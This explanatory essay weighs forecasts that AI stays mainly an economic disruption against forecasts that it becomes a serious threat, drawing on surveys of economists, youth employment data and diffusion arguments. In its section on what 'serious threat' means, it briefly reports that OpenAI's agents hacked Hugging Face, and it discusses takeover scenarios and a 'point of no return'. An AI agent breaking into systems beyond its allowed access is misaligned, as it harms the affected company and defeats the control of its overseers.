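# Will AI remain mainly an economic disruption for decades, or become a serious threat within 50 to 200 years?

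## What are the two predictions, and where do they part?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does mental work, such as writing, translating, programming and planning. Forecasters disagree about how soon it will match human ability in all areas and what would follow. Many expect AI to remain mainly an economic matter for decades. In this view, machines take over tasks, some workers lose their jobs or never get hired (job displacement), output rises, and institutions adjust much as they did to electricity or the computer. Those who expect this often make a second prediction, that AI may endanger humanity, but only in 50 to 200 years.

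In December 2026 the leading AI systems are large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text, and the "agents" that companies build on them to carry out long tasks with little supervision. They are strongest at programming. In July, Wiblin (2026) reported in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the best models often completed software tasks that take a professional 12 to 24 hours. AI systems have also solved famous open problems in mathematics. By August 2024 two in five American adults already used generative AI, according to a study that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Agents have since reached millions of people, and in May 2026 Anthropic, one of the leading developers, had revenue of $47 billion a year at its current rate. The models still make things up, and they are weak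 at messy, loosely specified work. Experimenters have put them in charge of a real café and a real shop, with staff, suppliers and paperwork to handle, and they still struggle to run a business.

Both predictions need dates and outcomes to be testable. The first could be that, until at least 2050, AI will affect human life mainly through jobs, wages, prices and output, and will cause no global catastrophe. A global AI catastrophe in 2040 would refute this prediction. It would also be wrong if AI's economic effects stayed trivial and AI mattered mainly for something else, such as war or politics.

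One reading of the second prediction is that AI will first become able to cause such a catastrophe, with a real chance of doing so, between 2076 and 2226. A threat that arrived in 2040 would refute this prediction too, and so would two centuries of highly capable AI that never came close to harming people on that scale. On a looser reading of "within 50 to 200 years", any date up to 2226 counts. A disaster in 2030 would then confirm the prediction, so the prediction would be no reason to put off worrying.

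Both predictions can come true, because the first runs to 2050 and the second starts in 2076. Neither covers the years in between. Neither supports the other, and even if the first comes true, AI could remain an economic matter permanently.

Both predictions conflict with a third view, that the danger is only years away. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises the AI 2027 scenario, in which AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and is far beyond it by early 2028. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Someone who gives odds of one in ten still thinks humanity will probably survive to 2036, but cannot agree that the threat is 50 years away.

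### What "serious threat" can mean

If a costly accident counts as a serious threat, the second prediction has already failed, because the harm came earlier than predicted. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wiblin recorded his review too early to cover the incident.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write up AI 2027, sets a higher bar in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines a "warning shot" as an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people about AI as much as the September 11 attacks frightened them about terrorism. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that one comes before what he calls the point of no return, after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. The point of no return is a useful concept because a threat is harder to observe than an event. If nothing terrible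 happens, one person can conclude that there was never any danger and another that the precautions worked. The concept separates the power to do harm from the harm itself, although deciding whether humanity has passed that point would still take judgement.

Forecasters also use two meanings in surveys that are more severe than these. A global catastrophe is the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today means more than 800 million people. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. The two overlap, but either can happen without the other. An engineered pandemic could kill a billion people and leave the survivors free to rebuild, while a dictatorship that AI made impossible to overthrow might kill few people and still count as existential. Gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as economies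 and states come to need them less, might also count as existential. For decades, it could look just like the economic disruption that the first prediction describes.

The choice of meaning changes even a single forecaster's numbers. Given companies' current safety efforts, Alexander sees a 20% chance that the first AIs past the point of no return will want to eliminate humanity. If they do not, he sees a 30% chance that humanity permanently loses its potential in some other way, such as under a regime with abhorrent values. That makes 20% for elimination and 44% for existential catastrophe (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30), assuming that AI passes the point of no return.

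### Four questions inside one dispute

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, reduces the argument to whether AI is "normal", a technology like electricity, the car and the internet. But "normal" combines several claims. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, rejects six theses, among them that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict speed limits hold back its progress, and that people can control it without first giving it the right goals. A reader could accept any of these and reject the others. The debate involves four separate questions: when human-level AI arrives, how fast ability grows after that, how fast the economy changes, and whether great ability brings great danger.

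A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Most timelines concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as skilled people, but definitions vary enough to change the date greatly. Alexander defines it as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The economist Tyler Cowen called OpenAI's model o3 AGI on its release in April 2025, a claim the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus scorned in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*. Cunningham (2026) uses a strict definition in *Taking AGI literally bananas*, assuming that AI labour and human labour are fully interchangeable. By that standard, AGI has not arrived if any step of production still has to wait for a person. An economist who expects such steps to slow growth after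 AGI is therefore describing the world before it, so part of the disagreement about dates is a disagreement about the economy.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The usual end point is superintelligence, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (elifland, bhalstead and colleagues, 2025) defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In AI 2027, takeoff lasts less than a year. Alexander's median is four years from AGI to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, and ten years to AI that could fit a century of technological progress into a single year. Others doubt that superintelligence is possible. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) argues that nobody knows how to build it or whether it can be built, and that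 if it can, it is many key innovations away.

AI could take off rapidly without the economy changing rapidly, because diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and habits, takes time. Alexander's median estimate is that ten years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. His median for genius-beating AI is shorter, so he expects superhuman systems to exist before human-level ones have finished spreading. The economist Charles Jones also expects growth to lag behind ability, though his argument does not depend on superintelligence. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he accepts that AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly but expects a modest effect on economic growth in the medium term. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Four Time Scales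 for Technology Development and Deployment*, allows more than 50 years of deployment at scale before a technology reshapes an economy. If any of them is right, calm economic figures in 2035 will be weak evidence of what the best systems can do.

Whether highly capable AI would be dangerous is a separate question. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, assume AI that outperforms humans in all economically valuable tasks and consider scenarios ranging from human extinction to abundance. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the destruction of humanity by AI a story that the industry itself has imposed. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025)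 examines the classic argument that self-improving AI leads to superintelligence and then to lethal failure, and finds none of these steps in the record of 2023 to 2025. That is a fair account of those years, but the warnings concern more capable systems than existed then.

People who agree on how fast AI will change the economy can still disagree about how dangerous it will be. In a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their case for slow economic change and their case that people can keep control of AI rest on largely different arguments, so a reader can coherently accept one without the other. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, for example, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually, but calls "deeply wrong" the idea that AI is a mere tool which people can control without technical breakthroughs.

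### Who holds which position

Crossing the date of AGI with the speed of the change that follows gives four positions, and each has a real defender.

Cowen predicts an early date but gradual change. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, he guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth, and he says this isn't because he is pessimistic about the models. In the talk that New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) describes, he still expected growth to rise from about 2% to about 2.5%.

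The AI Futures Project expects AGI to arrive early and rapid change to follow. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) finds that events are moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At 75% of that pace, AI would reach the group's "Automated Coder" milestone in mid-2027. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines that milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The group's forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-imposed delay would not prove them wrong.

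In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, the economist Robin Hanson gives about 2150 as his median date for human-level AI. He expects the world economy to double every few months once such AI costs no more to rent than a human worker. A late date therefore does not imply gradual change. On his view, ordinary economic life could continue for another century, followed by more change in five years than in the previous three hundred.

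| | Gradual change | Rapid change |
|---|---|---|
| **Early AGI** (here already, or within about ten years) | Cowen: AGI in 2025, growth of about 2.5% a year | AI Futures Project: superintelligence soon after AGI |
| **Late AGI** (several decades away or more) | Narayanan and Kapoor: transformation over decades | Hanson: AGI about 2150, then an economy that doubles every few months |

"Rapid" has two meanings in the right-hand column. The AI Futures Project uses it mainly for a jump in ability, while Hanson uses it for economic growth. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he doubted that one system would suddenly get far ahead of everything else, because most innovation consists of many small steps.

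Narayanan and Kapoor fit the "late" row only loosely. They give no date for AGI, and they expect the threshold for it to keep moving as automation changes which tasks have economic value. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* interprets Narayanan's comments as suggesting something very like AGI within the next few decades, and argues that "normal" is the wrong word for such a world.

Many people's views fall between the rows. The philosopher Toby Ord argues for "broad timelines", which spread the odds over many years, and thinks transformative AI is likely a decade away, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* lists a podcast with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, titled "AGI is still 30 years away", among the notable forecasts.

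### The nearest defenders of the long horizon

The exact prediction that AI will become a serious threat within 50 to 200 years has few defenders. Hanson matches it only on timing. In 2019 he thought AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. But he did not think it was likely to destroy much more value than other possible futures, and he expected concrete signs of trouble to appear before it was too late to act.

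Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) treats the danger from a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals differ from what people want, as real and says developers must eventually face it. It calls the prospect of such systems remote but doesn't estimate how many years away they are. Part of its case has not held up well. It found no sign in mid-2025 of the rapid improvement seen in 2022 and 2023, but Wiblin reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 40 benchmarks, has risen two to three times faster since September 2024 than before.

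Alexander's forecast gives some support to the long horizon. He puts even odds on AGI by 2034 and a 75% chance on the point of no return following within 50 years of it. The remaining 25% covers longer delays and the possibility that the point never comes. If AGI did arrive in 2034, a longer delay would put the danger in 2084 or later, inside the second prediction's window.

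## What has AI done to jobs so far, and what do economists expect by 2050?

Automation can destroy jobs in an occupation or create them. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain why by treating each job as a bundle of tasks that either a person or a machine might do. When machines take over some of the tasks, employers need fewer people for the same output. But the output gets cheaper, so customers buy more of it or spend what they save on other things, which raises demand for the tasks people still do. New tasks also appear, and people may do some of them better than machines.

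A hypothetical company employs 100 customer service representatives, and AI starts doing half of their work, such as resetting passwords and tracking parcels. If customers need as much help as before, the company now needs only 50 people. If cheaper support leads it to offer help at night and in more languages, and enquiries double, it needs 100 again. It may also hire ten people to check the AI's answers and placate customers who got wrong ones.

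In general, if AI does a share *a* of the work and volume grows by a factor *v*, the company needs 100 × *v* × (1 − *a*) people, plus any who do new tasks. To save every job, volume has to double when AI does half the work and grow tenfold when AI does 90%. If AI does everything, including the new tasks, no increase in demand will save jobs. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) describes the net effect on total employment as still uncertain.

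Since ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the number of older customer service representatives at American firms has held steady or grown, while the number of the youngest has fallen, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

### The gap among young Americans

That chart uses data from a larger study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The researchers used records from ADP, a payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time American workers a month up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how far a language model could take over or speed up their tasks, and compared workers of the same age in more and less exposed occupations.

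Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The economists found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in their sample rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and in 2022 about 57% of them worked in the more exposed occupations. Even if AI caused the entire gap, the missing jobs would equal little more than 1% of employment in the sample.

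The gap opened because firms hired fewer beginners, not because they fired young people faster. Workers have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs since 2022, and among the young that rate fell at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. Base pay has hardly adjusted.

Some evidence points to AI as a cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to classify occupations. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, but held up in those where people mostly work alongside it. The economists suggest that AI replaces knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures more easily than knowledge gained through practice. For example, a customer service representative can follow a script from the start, but learns from experience what to do when it fails.

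Other results weaken the case. Among firms in the data since 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When the economists allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halved to 9 points. Allowing for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to 8 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance in their data. The adjustment for education is hard to interpret because graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be hurting them because it is good at what universities teach.

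Occupations exposed to AI had also begun to diverge from unexposed ones before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, although by November 2022 they had returned to roughly their earlier relative position. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. The three economists' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. They describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

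### France and Canada

In October 2026 the Banque de France, the French central bank, published similar findings on hiring. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more since the end of 2022 in occupations where generative AI can most easily do or assist the work. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

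Less hiring does not necessarily mean fewer jobs, however. In France, fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that reported using AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. If employers hire less and workers also leave less, headcount can stay the same while newcomers find it harder to get hired.

Statistics Canada was more sceptical, finding little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The agency's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, January 2026) reported that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI.

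### Why the findings differ

The Canadian and American results conflict less than they first appear to, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare young people with one another, so their 19% figure doesn't capture any slump that hits all young people equally. An explanation of the overall fall in youth hiring has to include that slump, and AI would be a poor explanation for any fall in occupations it barely affects. AI and a general slump could both be hurting young people.

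Canada has a hiring slump. In *The Weakest Link*, the Centre for the Study of Living Standards, a Canadian research group, attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring. When firms stop hiring but keep their staff, people looking for a first job suffer most, whatever made the firms cautious. Mehdi and Frenette list several possible causes besides AI: adjustment after the pandemic, rapid demographic shifts and trade tensions with the United States.

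Interest rates could also explain the gap, because they rose sharply in 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared. Critics challenged the first version of the American study as soon as it came out in August 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Later data weaken the interest-rate explanation. The gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and it remains about 18 points when the economists adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to rates.

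Remote work is harder to rule out. *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) reports research suggesting that working from home weakens the incentive to hire young people. Jobs that people can do entirely on a computer at home are also natural targets for AI. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) makes this connection in the French figures, which show junior hiring in office occupations down 28%. In the American data, allowing for remote work reduces the gap only from 18 points to 15.

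Comparing firms gives a different answer from comparing occupations. If AI is causing the fall in early-career employment, the fall should be largest at firms that use AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Danish researchers found a fall like the American one, but no strong link to whether a firm had adopted generative AI. This is evidence against AI as the cause, but it isn't decisive. Growing firms may adopt new tools sooner, which would hide job losses, and a firm may put off hiring because of an AI system it hasn't bought yet.

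The American job market is weak for beginners generally, and AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring further in some occupations. Nobody has yet established by how much.

### What the economists forecast

The employment data stop in 2026, so any view of 2050 depends on judgement. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. The survey took eight hours on average, and most people invited did not complete it. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of Nobel laureates and other very well-known names. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers because junior and European economists were overrepresented.

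Respondents considered three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. Robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
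- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people in most mental and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI could use it as cheaply and reliably as people do. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. Some of those odds may already be dated. Wiblin reported that by July 2026 the best models often completed software tasks of 12 to 24 hours, which put AI near the slow scenario's programming mark more than four years early. That doesn't show similar progress in robotics or reliability.

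The economists' median forecast, which took into account their uncertainty about AI, was that the economy would grow 2.5% a year both from 2025 to 2029 and from 2045 to 2049. That is close to the 2.4% average from 2021 to 2025, but higher than government and private forecasters typically expect, which is about 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. The economists also expected labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62.6% in January 2025 to 58.3% in 2050. An ageing population accounts for part of that fall.

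If progress is rapid, the economists' median forecast for growth in 2045 to 2049 rises to 3.5% a year. The typical economist saw a 10% chance of growth below 1.0% and a 10% chance of growth above 7.0%. They expected labor force participation to fall to 55% by 2050, with a range from 45.5% to 61%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

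| Median forecast | Growth, 2045–49, all things considered | Growth, 2045–49, if progress is rapid | 10th to 90th percentile, rapid | Participation in 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% | 57.7% |

The "around 4%" in the paper's abstract is the forecast for experts overall, which is higher than the economists' own. One percentage point of growth compounds, so the American economy of 2050 would be 25% larger under the economists' rapid forecast than under their main one.

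Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would account for about 10 million of the lost jobs. The economists expect labour force participation in 2050 to be 59.2% after slow progress and 55.0% after rapid progress. Among the roughly 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, that 4.2-point difference is about 11 million people, which the researchers round down to 10 million. The estimate counts people who leave the labour force but not those who lose a job and keep looking. The economists expect unemployment to be only 6% in 2050 even after rapid progress.

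### What the economists disagree about

Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by separating the sources of variance, a measure of how widely forecasts spread. Most of the variance, about 80% for growth in 2050, comes from each economist's own uncertainty. The rest comes from disagreement between economists, who may differ on how likely rapid progress is or on what economic effects the same progress would have.

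Economists who agree on what AI will be able to do in 2030 can still disagree widely about how many people will be working in 2050. Differences in the odds they give each scenario account for 0.2% of the total variance in their forecasts of labor force participation in 2050, and differences in what they expect under the same scenario account for 39.7%. For economic growth in 2050, the figures are 0.3% and 19.4%.

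This result depends on the economists expecting rapid progress to have only a mild effect on growth. If rapid progress has probability *p* and changes growth by *d* percentage points, then uncertainty about whether it will happen adds a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)*d*². For growth in 2030, *p* is 0.14 and *d* is about 1, which gives 0.12. The total variance is about 2.2, so uncertainty about the scenario accounts for about 5% of it, as Karger and colleagues also found. Had the economists expected rapid progress to bring growth of 10% a year, *d* would be nearly 8 and the added variance would be about 7, more than three times the present total. The pace of AI could matter a great deal in a disagreement between one of these economists and the AI Futures Project.

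Respondents may also disagree about AI within the same scenario. One may imagine "rapid" progress that barely passes the threshold while another imagines progress far beyond it, and the method would count the resulting difference in their forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because respondents' written explanations suggest they understood the scenarios in broadly similar ways.

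### Do the rapid forecasts take their premise seriously?

If AI progresses rapidly, the economists expect white-collar work to make up about 20% of the labour force in 2050, almost the same share as in 2025. By then, AI would have been better than all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers for twenty years. At the growth rates they forecast, the economy would be about 2.3 times its 2025 size. If demand for white-collar work grew in step and the number of white-collar workers stayed roughly the same, AI would be doing only about 57% of that work (1 − 1 ÷ 2.3), by the formula used for the customer service department. For AI to do 90% of it, demand would have to grow tenfold or people would have to find an enormous number of new tasks. If neither happened, the forecast would imply that employers were leaving much of the AI's ability unused.

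The reason the economists give most often for expecting this is that electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. The survey's instructions encouraged this reasoning by stating that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or integration problems might limit its use. Some economists expect human labour to remain a bottleneck in parts of the economy. Others point to shortages of energy and chips, the time needed to build data centres, trade wars, climate change or an ageing population. Several doubt that a developed economy can sustain growth above 10%, since none ever has.

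These reasons are stronger for 2030 than for 2050. A power plant takes years to build, but the 2050 forecasts cover two decades. The need for human workers could plausibly limit automation in care and personal services, where customers may want a person, and the economists expect care and service jobs to grow to 57% of the labour force. Yet the scenario includes robots that can help in any home. Respondents who departed from the scenarios as written mostly assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics, so some of their forecasts assumed weaker robots than the scenario described. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that the historical charts in the survey may have pulled the answers towards past growth rates.

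The 3.5% is therefore best read as a forecast for a world with very capable AI that much of the economy is slow to use. The economists may be right about that world, but they have not shown that rapid progress would lead to it. Their ranges are more informative here than their medians. Growth of 7% would double the economy in about ten years, and participation of 45.5% would mean tens of millions of people had left the workforce.

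Some economists also mentioned war, social collapse and existential risk in their explanations, but as things that might reduce GDP.

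## Why might AI take decades to change the economy?

The economists' forecasts for 2050 assume that businesses will be slow to use what AI can do. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the fullest case for this, arguing that firms and institutions take decades to adapt to a powerful technology, however good it gets. Two other arguments for slow change are about how long AI's abilities will take to develop. Ege Erdil, formerly of the research group Epoch AI, thinks AI won't be able to do all the work that people can do remotely until about 2045. Robin Hanson thinks human-level AI will probably not arrive until about 2150. Only Hanson's date falls between 2076 and 2226, the second prediction's window for AI becoming a serious threat.

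### From the laboratory to the workplace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Kapoor and Narayanan divide the route from laboratory to economy into four stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion may require new habits, new forms of organisation and new laws. In a talk based on the paper, Narayanan used programming as an example. Researchers develop language models, a company builds a code editor around them, individuals start making simple apps, and eventually software becomes highly personalised.

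A company can now release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but faster release does little to speed up the steps that come after it. Those people still have to find out what the model is good for, and their employers have to change procedures, contracts and job descriptions.

The best-known precedent is the electrification of factories. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, and for nearly 40 years electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics, according to the economic historian Paul David, whose research Kapoor and Narayanan cite. A steam-powered factory typically ran all its machines from one engine, through shafts and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts gained little. The big gains came when they rebuilt their factories around the production line. This required new buildings, new ways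 of controlling the work, and workers with more autonomy, whom firms had to hire and train differently. Each industry had to work out the details by experiment.

With the same delay after ChatGPT's launch in 2022, AI's large productivity gains would come around 2060. One precedent isn't enough to predict a date, but it shows how a technology can be useful and widespread for decades before output rises much.

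Adoption is slowest where mistakes can kill people or ruin their lives. Kapoor and Narayanan looked at about 50 kinds of software that make predictions about individuals, such as whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. Newer methods are often more accurate in tests, but they can fail in ways that the tests miss. The hospital software company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was drawing on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

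Self-driving cars have developed slowly for a related reason. Developers need data from real roads to improve the software, but they can't put many more cars on the road until the current version is safe enough. Repeating this cycle has taken more than two decades. By contrast, AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, could lose millions of games without hurting anyone, and it became better than any human within hours.

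Most office work is less dangerous than driving, so Kapoor and Narayanan give other reasons to expect slow change there. One is that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so a model can't learn it by reading. Companies may also refuse to share private data with AI developers, so lessons from one firm may not help the next. In their September 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology, they add that earlier software has already sped up many of the tasks that AI does well, while the bottlenecks often depend on regulation. For example, air traffic controllers still use mid-20th-century technology, even though the drawbacks of delaying upgrades are obvious.

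Narayanan and Kapoor extended the argument to law in February 2026, writing with Justin Curl that AI will not automatically make legal services cheaper. One reason, which they had already given in the guide, is that competing sides may fight harder when both become more productive. For example, if each side in a lawsuit can draft documents at a tenth of the old cost, each may file ten times as many.

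In May 2026 they restated their argument about jobs in a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, but accepted that an attacker can use AI without waiting for slow organisations to adopt it. They also examined Google's announcement that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. They pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google did not disclose how much work had gone into it. This fits their expectation that people will spend more of their time specifying and checking what AI does. They still accepted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

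That concession does little damage to their argument, which does not depend on AI being weak. They wrote in the guide that readers who came to agree with them after the disappointing release of GPT-5 might have misunderstood the argument. A breakthrough the next day should not change anyone's mind either, they added.

### Adoption and revenue in 2026

The study behind the claim that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024 also estimated that Americans used it for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours, enough to raise labour productivity by between 0.125% and 0.875%. Both ends of the range imply that an hour of work with AI produces about 25% more than an hour without it. At that rate, people would have to use AI for 40% of their working hours to raise productivity by 10%.

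By December 2026 a quarter of American businesses were using AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, and that share was flat. This is roughly what Kapoor and Narayanan would expect four years after ChatGPT. But both surveys count companies without measuring how much each one uses AI or gains from it. A bank that saves 1% on its call centre counts the same as a software firm that has reorganised all its work, so AI's effects could be growing even though the share of companies reporting them is flat.

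Judging by sales, the change looks much faster. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times the $1.4 billion it made a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). Quarterly growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, but at that rate revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

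Both sets of figures can be right if a minority of customers use AI very heavily. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, according to the same Census data. Programming also lacks most of the obstacles that Kapoor and Narayanan describe. Programmers write their work down, can test it in minutes, and can usually undo a mistake. Their theory is consistent with both fast adoption in software and slow adoption in hospitals. The important question is how much of the remaining office work resembles programming. Revenue measures what customers spend on AI, which may be more than they gain from it. McKinsey's figure suggests that many have yet to gain much.

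### Can AI help install itself?

AI may be able to do some of the work of reorganizing a firm around it, which a dynamo could not do for a factory. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman's analysis of the essay, raises the objection that companies had to restructure jobs to suit earlier technologies, whereas AI might adapt itself to the job. An agent could read a firm's documents, write the software to connect itself to an old database and draft training material for staff. Newman adds that the economy may change even if slow firms do not, because their customers may go to start-ups, companies in countries with little regulation and companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws.

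An example in the guide supports the objection, although Kapoor and Narayanan use it to make the opposite point. OpenAI had offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, for almost a year, yet fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. Their use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Users' habits had been the barrier, and OpenAI got around them by changing the product.

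Kapoor and Narayanan reply that many limits lie outside the technology, so better technology can't remove them. This is a good answer where the obstacle is getting permission. An AI agent can prepare an application to a medical regulator, but it can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for two years. The answer is weaker where the obstacle is effort or know-how, as it was for factory owners who had electricity but didn't yet know how to arrange their machines. A 40-year delay therefore looks too long for much office work, though it may be about right for hospitals and air traffic control.

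AI companies can also adopt their own systems without waiting for the rest of the economy, because they have no customers to persuade and few regulators to satisfy. Second Thoughts notes that coding is unusually easy to improve inside a laboratory, and that an AI that became superb at it might acquire general skills that carry over to other work. Kapoor and Narayanan respond that benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, so the pace of research matters less. But a laboratory that hands its research to AI has already deployed it, and AI's abilities could then rise a long way while surveys of ordinary businesses barely changed. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

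Current economic figures can't yet settle whether AI will take decades to change the economy. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that Thompson accepts the case for slow effects on jobs because growth has been average and unemployment is below 5%. But someone who expects upheaval in the 2030s could predict the same figures for 2026. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that a gradual start doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, goes further in *Import AI 458* (2026), arguing that nobody can treat AI as a normal technology if it advances as much as he expects.

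### Why Erdil expects remote work to last until about 2045

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, forecasts when AI will fully automate remote work, meaning every job a person could do from home. His median is about 20 years from April 2025, with a 30% chance that it happens within ten.

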